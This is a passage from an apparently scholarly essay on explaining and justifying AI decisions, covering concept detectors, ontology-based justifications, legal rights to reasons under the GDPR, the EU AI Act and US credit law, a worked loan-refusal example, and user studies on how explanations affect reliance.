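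A concept detector for "low expected costs" would work well here, and an intervention test would confirm that the output depends on the concept. With the axiom that patients with low expected costs have low need, the ranking would also follow logically. The fault is in the axiom, and no examination of the network would reveal it. Somebody has to know why two equally ill patients can cost different amounts. (If the purpose were to save money, expected costs might be a perfectly good ground, so whether a concept supports an output depends on what the decision is for.)

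A reliabilist also has to decide what the program should be reliable at, since it predicted costs reliably but did not reliably assess need. Baum and colleagues would want the hospital to know that costs drove the ranking. That knowledge is valuable in this case because a well-informed reader can use it to identify which assumption to question.

The views differ most about the scanner. A reliabilist accepts the diagnosis if the network is usually right in this hospital, and would want new tests before another hospital used it. On Vandenburgh's view, a doctor can't gain knowledge from the output alone, because the network might easily have reported pneumonia for a healthy patient on the same machine. Baum and colleagues would reject the justification as a confabulation. Babic and colleagues could accept it, since the fluid is there and is a good reason for the diagnosis.

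The reader can't tell this case from the one in which the fluid caused the output, because the justification is worded the same in both. An intervention, such as removing the scanner's traces from the image, could distinguish the two cases.

In the loan example, the justification fails on every view, but the refusal could still be correct because the applicant may have debts that the justification doesn't mention. A reliabilist would still believe the output if the program had a good enough record. Baum and colleagues would want another reason for the refusal, and so would Babic and colleagues, but the two groups would want different reasons. Finding that the missed payment never happened is at least a warning that the program or its detectors have the wrong records.

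### What a correlated concept can still do

A concept that merely accompanies the output can be good evidence that the output is true. The odds formula shows how good. Suppose that 80% of a network's pneumonia reports are right, which is odds of 4 to 1. A separate detector reports fluid in 90% of the patients who really have pneumonia and in 20% of the network's false alarms. When it reports fluid, the odds become

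4 × 0.90 / 0.20 = 18 to 1

so the diagnosis is about 95% likely to be right. It makes no difference to this calculation whether the network used the fluid. A doctor who wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia has learned something important.

The calculation depends on the detector adding information beyond the main network's diagnosis. If the detector infers fluid from that diagnosis, it may report fluid for every patient the network classifies as ill. The two probabilities are then both 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. To rule this out, researchers have to measure the detector's accuracy on the pictures that the main network misclassifies, because an average over all pictures can hide the problem.

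A correlated concept does not explain why the network produced its output, even if it is strong evidence for the diagnosis. The network might give the same diagnosis with the fluid removed from the image, or a different one when the scanner is replaced and the fluid is still there. The concept can therefore help a doctor judge this patient's diagnosis, but it does not reliably predict the network's output when the usual correlation no longer holds.

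### What each view accepts from an ontology

Reliabilists don't need a justification for each output, but they can use an ontology in two ways. Durán wants algorithms to be connected to accepted knowledge, either because developers build that knowledge in or because experts later assess the outputs against it. A neuro-symbolic system with sound axioms is connected in the first way, and checking an ordinary network's outputs against an ontology helps with the second. If many outputs contradict the axioms, that is evidence that the network or its detectors are unreliable. Durán even allows that someone could object to the face classifier by showing that it ignored everything that matters to criminality, and a concept-based explanation could reveal this.

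Baum and colleagues can accept an ontology-based justification as an account of the system's reasons only if its concepts contributed to the output. For an ordinary network, showing this requires intervention tests on the concepts and some evidence that the network combines them as the axioms do. A system that computes its output from the axioms meets this condition more easily, provided its concepts are named correctly. For example, the XOR model that swapped its digits would give Herbert an accurate account of its derivation but the wrong facts about the digits.

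A justification contributes most to knowledge when the reader can check it. A doctor who sees the fluid on the X-ray, and knows what it indicates, no longer relies on the network happening to be right. But many of the outputs people want from AI, such as the risk that a cancer will return, involve patterns that no doctor can confirm by looking.

Babic and colleagues could accept the most from an ontology, because they don't require a justification to match the network's computation if its facts are true and its axioms give good grounds. But they would need more from the axioms than most ontologies provide. An ontology of trains or diseases describes what things are, which can support a classification. To support a decision about who should get a kidney, the axioms would also have to specify how much urgency, expected benefit and waiting time should count, and people who agree on all the medical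 facts can disagree about that.

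## Giving reasons to the person affected

Someone who is refused a kidney or a loan may dispute both the facts and the rules behind the decision. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, describes accountability as a relationship in which one party must justify its conduct to another and may face a sanction if the other finds the justification inadequate. A logically valid justification can still be inadequate in this sense, because the person may have good grounds for rejecting one of its premises.

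### Explaining a decision and making it acceptable

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. An explanation describes how the decision was actually made, and succeeds if the recipient understands it. A justification gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable, and succeeds if the recipient can regard the decision as legitimate, even when it goes against them.

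A bank might explain why it refused a loan by telling the applicant that their income is below the threshold for the monthly instalments. The applicant may then ask who chose that threshold and why. The bank starts to justify the refusal when it answers that the threshold keeps people from taking on debts they can't repay, and that it offers other products to applicants who narrowly miss it.

This resembles the distinction between explanatory and normative reasons, but Tajouri and colleagues also want a justification to win over the person who receives it. They take this idea from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who treated argument as an attempt to gain an audience's agreement and thought that no argument is binding in itself. From the philosopher Jürgen Habermas they take several models of rational action, which they turn into four ways of giving reasons:

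| Model | What an explanation offers | What a justification offers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A correct account of how the algorithm works | Evidence that the algorithm meets scientific standards |
| Norm-oriented | The norms that the designers actually followed | A norm that the decision complies with, whether or not the designers had it in mind |
| Expressive | The motives and values behind the designers' choices | Values that the recipient shares |
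| Communicative | A dialogue that helps the recipient understand | A dialogue about whether the decision is legitimate |

A logical justification is closest to the norm-oriented kind, since its axioms can support an output that the network reached in some other way.

Agreement is a doubtful test of a justification, because people sometimes accept bad reasons. Tajouri and colleagues themselves describe a company whose program rejects every job applicant from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby people to support the local economy, which sounds responsible but may hide a wish to exclude poorer or ethnic-minority applicants.

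Elsewhere they describe a justification as giving reasons that a reasonable person could accept. This is a better test, since a reasonable person who knew the company's motive would presumably reject its story. But under this test, what matters most is whether the reasons are good and true, and the recipient's actual agreement is only a sign that they are good.

### University admissions in France

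Tajouri and colleagues apply their four models to Parcoursup, the national platform through which French school leavers have applied to university since 2018. Under the previous system, universities often drew lots between equally good candidates for crowded subjects such as medicine and law. France's highest administrative court pointed out in 2017 that this had no legal basis. Under Parcoursup, rejected candidates still lodge about 23,000 appeals a year with the regional education authorities, and a single department can receive another 500 to 1,000 requests for a place or for the reasons behind a rejection.

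The study draws much of its evidence from a 2024 book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, *Contester Parcoursup*. It finds that the reasons candidates get fail under all four models:

- The technical assistance concentrates on how the algorithm works, but candidates want to know things like which courses are worth applying for.
- The platform's designers point out that it complies with the law. Candidates mostly don't dispute this. They object that good students deserve to study what they choose.
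- The ministry values efficient matching, while families complain that the process is dehumanised and that everyone hides behind the algorithm.
- Candidates want to make their case to the people who run the course, but they usually get a standard letter.

Universities sometimes also conceal their real reasons for a decision. According to the book, the regulations forbid universities to select master's students by grades, but the director of one law programme said that it does so. The national platform for master's courses then records a rejected candidate's level as "satisfactory" and an admitted candidate's as "excellent". One woman with a good academic record and internships in the profession applied for a master's degree to become a notary. When the university rejected her, she felt it had ignored her internships and career plan.

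If the university chose by grades, she needed to know that, because it would have given her legal grounds to appeal. A more persuasive letter would not have helped her much.

Tajouri and colleagues conclude that dialogue is the most promising remedy, though they did not test it and acknowledge that French universities are short of staff. Dialogue also can't create more places. A psychology department head admits that very good candidates may miss out because places are limited, so someone who believes merit guarantees a place is unlikely to accept any truthful answer.

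### Norms outside the system

Henin and Le Métayer drew a similar distinction in *Beyond Explainability* (2022). As Tajouri and colleagues describe it, an explanation is descriptive and intrinsic because it gives the person knowledge about the system. A justification is normative and extrinsic because it is an assessment of whether the outcome is good, based on something outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. The person can contest the decision, and the decision-maker then has to defend it by reference to that norm.

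Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dialogue. A bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above 45%, and cites a national credit regulation. The applicant replies that a new permanent job has raised their income. The bank answers that the rule exists to prevent excessive debt and must apply to everyone equally. The applicant can now check, for example, whether the bank calculated the ratio from the new income, whether the regulation sets a limit of 45%, and whether it allows exceptions.

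Without an outside norm, a bank could justify any decision by turning its own habits into axioms. If it wrote an axiom that anyone with a certain spending pattern is unsuitable for a loan, refusing those applicants would follow logically.

Tajouri and colleagues disagree with Henin and Le Métayer that a justification must refer to an external norm, and put more weight on winning the recipient's agreement. Requiring a norm seems safer for a refused applicant, because a regulator or a court can check the decision against it even if the bank and the applicant never agree.

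Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people can contest an algorithm's decisions better if it helps them understand why the decisions are correct than if its workings are transparent. This is plausible when the mistake is in the stated justification, because the person can find it there. But if a bank refuses an applicant on an unlawful ground and can also give a sound justification for the refusal, that justification doesn't help the applicant. Legislators and courts have mostly asked for the grounds the decision-maker actually used.

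### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

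Tajouri and colleagues note that fully automated decisions are relatively rare, but the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the term broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

In February 2025, the CJEU explained what Article 15 requires in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she failed Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so she had good reason to ask why she was refused.

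The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

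Article 15 therefore requires the reasons that were used to reach the decision. A derivation that merely fits the refusal would presumably not be enough, since the reasoner did not use it to reach the score. The article does not require the reasons to be good. Article 22 lets people contest a decision, which implies that decisions can be wrong, but it sets no standard for judging them. Other parts of the GDPR require fair processing and accurate data. *"Just" Algorithms* (2021) argues that organisations should go further and issue a justification statement to show that their system is not unfair or discriminatory.

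This is how the court interpreted the two articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a wider package of digital reforms.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when an employee makes the final decision based on the system's output. This right too concerns the reasons that played a part in the decision, so a bank could comply by accurately describing the criterion it used, even if that criterion was a poor one.

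It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July delayed some of its rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the delayed sections include the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that nobody can use the right until that rule applies.

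In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal ones. A lender can't simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

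This is the clearest example of a duty to give the reasons used, whether or not they are good. The Act separately rules out some reasons by forbidding discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, but the reasons it allows can still be poor.

### A refused loan

Suppose Lena applies for a loan of €12,000. The bank's neural network reads her application form and three years of account transactions, and predicts a probability of 0.62 that she will not repay. The bank refuses anyone above 0.5. Concept detectors and the bank's ontology supply this justification:

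| Premise | Meaning |
|---|---|
| HighDebt(lena) | Lena spends more than 45% of her income on debt repayments. |
| MissedPayments(lena) | Lena has missed at least two payments in the past two years. |
| HighDebt ⊓ MissedPayments ⊑ HighRisk | Whoever has high debt and missed payments is a high risk. |
| HighRisk ⊑ Refuse | The bank refuses everyone who is a high risk. |

These four premises entail Refuse(lena), and none of them is redundant. Lena can dispute the facts, the axiom about risk, the link between the premises and the network's output, or the bank's policy.

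Documents can settle a dispute about the facts. Suppose the bank's records show that Lena repays €940 a month from an income of €2,000, or 47%. She produces a letter showing that she has paid off a loan that cost her €80 a month. Her repayments are then €860, or 43%, so HighDebt(lena) is false and the refusal no longer follows.

The bank should then correct the record and rerun both the network and the reasoner. If the network still predicts that Lena will not repay, the bank has no justification for the refusal and has to look for another reason or approve the loan. If the records were right and only the detector was wrong, correcting the fact will not change the prediction, because the network never used the detector's output.

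Now suppose the 47% is correct. Lena can accept both facts and still deny that they make her a high risk. In another of Tajouri and colleagues' dialogues, an applicant missed payments because of a short illness and has paid on time ever since. If this is also true of Lena, the relevant evidence is how similar borrowers behaved. Suppose the bank has had 400 borrowers with high debt and missed payments, and 60 of them (15%) failed to repay. Of the 400, 50 had recovered from an illness and then paid on time for a year, and only 3 of those 50 (6%) failed to repay.

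These figures favour Lena only slightly. With only 50 people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. The bank also doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the ones it accepted were probably safer than average.

If the bank accepts Lena's objection, it has to write the exception into the axiom:

HighDebt ⊓ MissedPayments ⊓ ¬Recovered ⊑ HighRisk

The reasoner does not treat unrecorded facts as false, so the refusal now follows only if somebody establishes ¬Recovered(lena). The new axiom therefore puts the burden of proof on the bank. If the bank used a detector that output "not recovered" whenever it found no sign of recovery, the burden would in practice return to Lena.

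Lena may also suspect that the network refused her because of her postcode. Her own documents can't settle this, because it is a question about the network. The bank has to change the inputs and rerun it. Suppose it gets these results:

| Change to the input | Predicted probability of not repaying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | Refuse |
| Repayments reduced to 30% of income | 0.59 | Refuse |
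| Missed payments removed | 0.60 | Refuse |
| Both of these changes | 0.56 | Refuse |
| Postcode changed to a richer area | 0.44 | Approve |

Debt and missed payments raised the prediction slightly, but the network would have refused Lena without them. It would have approved her if she had a different postcode. The justification is still valid, and all its premises may be true, but it omits the postcode, which made the difference. A US lender that gave only debt and missed payments as its reasons would probably break the rule on principal reasons, and a European company that did the same would not have described the principles it actually applied.

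If changing the postcode had made no difference, that would have been weaker evidence, because the network might also infer Lena's neighbourhood from the shops in her transactions. The bank would have to change those as well.

Applicants usually can't run such tests. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a woman in a similar position, whose lender has told her that her credit history is too short and her debts too high. She has no evidence with which to challenge this explanation. The paper proposes "counterfactual interrogation rights", which would let people submit altered inputs, see whether the outcome changes, and use the results in an appeal. The lender would not have to disclose the network's internals.

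If a loan officer made the final decision, testing the network is not enough. The applicant also needs to understand how the officer used the network's recommendation, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out.

Lena's last option is to accept the facts, the prediction and the network's reasons, but deny that the bank should refuse people on those grounds. She might argue that it is unfair to penalise people for payments they missed while ill. Repayment data can't settle this, because the illness may predict future defaults and still be an unfair ground for refusal.

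The first question is where the policy comes from. If a regulation sets the 45% limit, its text should show whether the bank may make exceptions. If the bank chose the limit, Lena can ask who approved it and whether it conflicts with disability discrimination law. The bank needs to have kept this information because, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded.

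Lena can also ask whether the bank applies the policy to everyone. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of a lender that requires a higher salary from one applicant than from another for the same credit decision. As with the unequal credit-score minimums in the previous section, somebody has to compare decisions to discover this. A regulator or a court may be able to get the records needed, but Lena usually can't.

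A court can settle whether the policy is lawful. Lena may still think it is unfair, and her remaining options are to persuade the bank to change its policy or the legislature to change the law.

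## What people do with concept-based justifications

Lena could dispute the refusal because she knew what "missed payments" meant. Concepts that a program finds are not always this clear, and even a clear justification may not help people decide whether to accept an output.

### Whether people find the concepts meaningful

Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022) tested the concepts that ECII, the fast concept induction program, finds in a hierarchy of Wikipedia categories in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*. They made 45 pairs of picture sets, such as eight bedrooms and eight parks, and used lists of up to seven concepts to describe what distinguished the first set from the second. People wrote some of the lists, and ECII generated others. ECII also generated a third kind of list after the researchers shuffled the two sets together, so these lists named things in the pictures that did not distinguish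 the original sets.

The researchers recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 296. Participants saw two lists at a time and chose the one they thought was more accurate. They preferred the human lists to ECII's 87% of the time, and ECII's to the shuffled ones 87% of the time. Results varied a lot between pairs. ECII's list beat the human list for poolrooms and driveways by 75 votes to 23, but lost to the shuffled list for valleys and yards by 74 to 24.

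Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, repeated the experiment with lists from GPT-4 in place of the shuffled ones. The 265 participants in the analysis preferred the human lists over ECII's lists 83% of the time, the human lists over GPT-4's lists 69% of the time, and GPT-4's lists over ECII's lists 63% of the time. Many of GPT-4's neuron labels name the kind of scene, and one of its lists also began that way, with "supermarket" and "grocery store".

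These participants judged descriptions of photographs, not of a network. In a second experiment, Widmer and colleagues used a real classifier, which decided from a photograph's object labels whether it showed, for example, a kitchen. They showed 100 people two groups of photographs, such as kitchens the classifier had recognised and other rooms it had mistaken for kitchens, and asked which group a list described. They scored the answers with d′, which measures how well people tell two things apart, with 0 meaning guessing. ECII's lists scored between 1.7 and 2.1, and the human lists scored at least 3.0. So ECII can describe a classifier's mistakes well enough for people to recognise them as a group. The experiment did not test whether the lists help people spot a mistake in a single new picture.

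### Different labels, different explanations

A meaningful explanation can still depend more on the labelled pictures than on the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20K and Pascal. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. For corn fields, Pascal's list included "dog". The researchers suspect that the differences come from what the collections contain, since dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and only 0.5% of the ADE20K ones.

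Researchers labelled 123 of a classifier's neurons twice, once using the ADE20K picture collection and once using Pascal, and 60 got very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" using ADE20K and "horse" using Pascal. The classifier was the same both times, so when the labels differ this much, at least one describes the neuron poorly. They recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data, but few large collections have concept labels, so researchers often have little choice.

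Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are used to explain, which casts doubt on whether the concepts are steps towards the output. If a network recognises bathrooms partly by their toilets, one would expect toilets to be easier to learn than bathrooms. The researchers trained linear classifiers for concepts on a standard network's activations and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for "toilet", 18.8% for "shower" and 11.1% for "bathtub". The median was 7.6% for all the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The network may still use toilets, which can be small or partly hidden in a photograph. But if it recognises bathrooms more reliably than the objects in them, it must also be using something else.

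Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. They divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups marked which concepts were present in a picture, and their marks, combined with the explanation's weights, predicted which of four options the network had output. The fourth group predicted the output from ten example pictures per class.

| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Outputs predicted correctly |
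|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Concepts were barely more useful than examples, even though the researchers had excluded every picture whose explanation would have pointed to the wrong output. When asked how many concepts they wanted, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Logical justifications have an advantage here because they are minimal; for example, the one for the long freight train cited only two facts.

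### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

An explanation can raise trust, satisfaction or agreement without making decisions more accurate. If a system is right 80% of the time, a person who accepts all its outputs is also right 80% of the time. To do better, they have to reject some of the wrong outputs without rejecting too many of the right ones.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept-based decision support in two studies with 705 people recruited online. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the concepts included "time pressure". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, and the concepts included features such as a striped chest. Participants got no support, the model's label alone, the label with six concepts, or the label with six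 concepts they could edit. Each person classified ten items, two of which the model got wrong.

| Support | Emails, accuracy | Sparrows, accuracy | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

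(The approximate figures follow from the two columns before them and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.)

People with concepts did better than people without support, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the label. They also barely beat the 80% they would have scored by accepting every model output. For sparrows, the concepts seem to have helped mainly by making people more willing to follow the model when it was right. Wrong labels appear to have misled people with or without concepts, though the differences for wrong outputs were not statistically significant.

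The results for emails were more encouraging. When the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), but justifications should help people notice the model's mistakes in this way. For example, a reader who sees that an email contains no time pressure may start to doubt a verdict based on time pressure.

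Participants mostly edited the concepts that needed correcting. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. In each study, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy with editable sparrow concepts to 86%, significantly above the 79% for labels alone. But the groups being compared are then no longer randomly assigned, and people who edit may also look at the birds more carefully. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, which is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

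Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups. However, people who had edited concepts rated the model lower than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a human novice. In the sparrow study, they were also the most accurate group, so a developer who judged the design by trust ratings might have rejected it.

### When people make the corrections

Koh and colleagues showed that bottleneck models improve when a program replaces wrong concept values with correct ones. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the corrections. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a model that used 22 clinical concepts, and seven participants edited concept values. Their edits generally maintained or improved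 the accuracy of those values but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors did.

The doctors were right in about 78% of cases whether or not they made edits. Their diagnosis matched the model's first answer in 77.5% of cases, although the model was right on only 70% of the images. So in at least 7.5% of cases a doctor and the model made the same mistake. The study can't show whether the doctors would have made these mistakes without the model, because every doctor had its help.

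Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with a model's advice. People who also saw the model's concepts agreed with it more and made more accurate moves than those who saw only the advice. Letting people edit the concepts raised agreement further but had no significant effect on accuracy. With only 13 people in each of eight groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

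### Explanations for doctors and patients

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) describes a system that names the features dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles. In the study, 116 clinicians were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when they saw these explanations than when they saw a conventional AI's diagnoses.

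The group's next study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tested whether explanations also improved accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with explanations as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for melanomas and for moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They saw the same images both times, always with the explanations second, so part of this small gain could come from seeing each image again.

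Explanations can help people accept a correct output. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied how people without medical training understand radiology reports. When they would have started from a wrong reading and the AI was right, 88.9% of final answers were correct with explanations, compared with 76.4% without.

Wrong outputs are the greater danger. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model increased doctors' agreement with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak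 and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment with 28 healthcare professionals in which displaying high confidence scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and less accurate breast cancer decisions.

Doctors' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to these effects. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis, yet half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues showing that clinicians may rely on AI advice even when they say they are sceptical of it.

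### Reasons that physicians could check

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether people resist wrong outputs when they can check the reasons against a source. They used CORA, a language model that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

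Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and for most questions a majority of them found at least one supporting citation. The published percentages imply that such a majority found support for 85% of CORA's right answers but also 46% of its wrong ones. By the odds formula from the discussion of persuasive reasons, apparent support therefore raises the odds that an answer is right from 7:1 to 13:1.

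When physicians had first answered correctly and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations after reading CORA's answer, so some may have found a citation supportive because they were already persuaded. The experiment also had no group that saw the answers without citations.

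A justification that uses ontology concepts can rest on a detector's mistake, such as reporting fluid on an X-ray that shows only an ambiguous shadow. A doctor can check the reported fact and still accept it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* mentions a partial remedy, which is for the interface to prompt users to think the case through. In the 2021 study it draws on, users often deferred to wrong suggestions without such prompts.

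### Explanations that contain no information

If people respond merely to being given a reason, an empty or irrelevant one, which researchers call a placebic explanation, should work as well as a relevant one. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged the size of a model's errors. All participants saw the model's inputs, a numerical breakdown of each input's influence, and the model's performance figures. Some also received a written explanation of the case, while others received one written for a different case.

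| Written explanation | Judgements | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this case | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different case | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Both real and irrelevant explanations raised confidence, although the evidence for the irrelevant ones was borderline (p = 0.051). The real explanations helped so little with this task that irrelevant ones could match them while helping hardly at all, so the result does not show that explanations in general are placebos.

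*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that, in chess puzzles, people did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic (empty) ones. It also describes an earlier study of a system that recommended healthy choices, in which placebic explanations changed users' trust as much as real ones did. Measuring trust may therefore not reveal whether an explanation is good or empty, even when measuring performance does.

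People often accept reasons for wrong outputs, so their acceptance does not show that a reason is good. Nor does it show that the network used the reason. But users cannot act on a reason that nobody can check. With a reason such as "there is time pressure in this email", they know what to look for.

### Testing faithful and unfaithful justifications

A better experiment would compare faithful and unfaithful justifications that people find equally plausible. Suppose intervention tests have confirmed that one network diagnoses pneumonia from fluid in the lung and another from the type of scanner. Both networks give the justification "there is fluid in the lung". When the networks agree, two groups of doctors, each using one network, would see identical screens, so faithfulness could not affect which diagnoses they accept. The experiment therefore also needs cases where the networks disagree,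 such as X-rays from another hospital.

A simple version could use the traffic-signal pictures and a network that uses only the bottom signals. One group of participants reads that the network answered "on" because a bottom signal is on, and another reads that it did so because a top signal is on. Both signals are on in the picture, and neither justification sounds more likely. The participants then predict the network's output for new pictures in which only a top signal is on. If the justifications affect their understanding, the first group should correctly predict "off" and the second should wrongly predict "on", even if both groups rated their justifications equally highly.

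A medical version of the test would use two findings that both support a diagnosis, only one of which drives the network. Independent doctors would rate the plausibility of each justification beforehand, and the test would include both right and wrong outputs. For an 80% chance of a significant result, each group would need about 216 judgements of wrong outputs if the improvement were like the one for emails, from 55% to 68% of wrong outputs. The dermatology experts in Furby and colleagues' study made 36 judgements in total.

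*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) used a fairly similar design. It paired classifiers of different accuracy with high-fidelity explanations, random explanations or none. For a classifier of middling accuracy, users' labelling decisions showed the most trust with high-fidelity explanations and the most mistrust with random ones. But random explanations often look nonsensical, so users could have been reacting to implausibility rather than unfaithfulness.

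*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested unfaithful explanations on clinicians, who chose insulin doses in ten cases without knowing that the explanations were faulty. The researchers had shuffled which contribution to the dose was assigned to each patient feature, and experts then checked that no item matched even a rare but plausible clinical situation. The study is therefore a good test of whether doctors read explanations critically, but it leaves out plausible false explanations, which would be the hardest to catch.

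*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in the reasoning that accompanied a model's right and wrong verdicts, and asked people whether they noticed any. It counted how often people missed an error while reporting high trust or agreement.

| Planted error | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A missing step | 42% | 35% |
| A contradiction | 11% | 14% |
| An invented claim | 9% | 12% |

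The experiment concerned flaws in the text, not mismatches between the text and what the model had computed. Still, the result for missing steps is worrying for ontology-based justifications. A justification that cites fluid but leaves out the scanner contains no contradiction or invented claim, so a reader would have to notice the omission.
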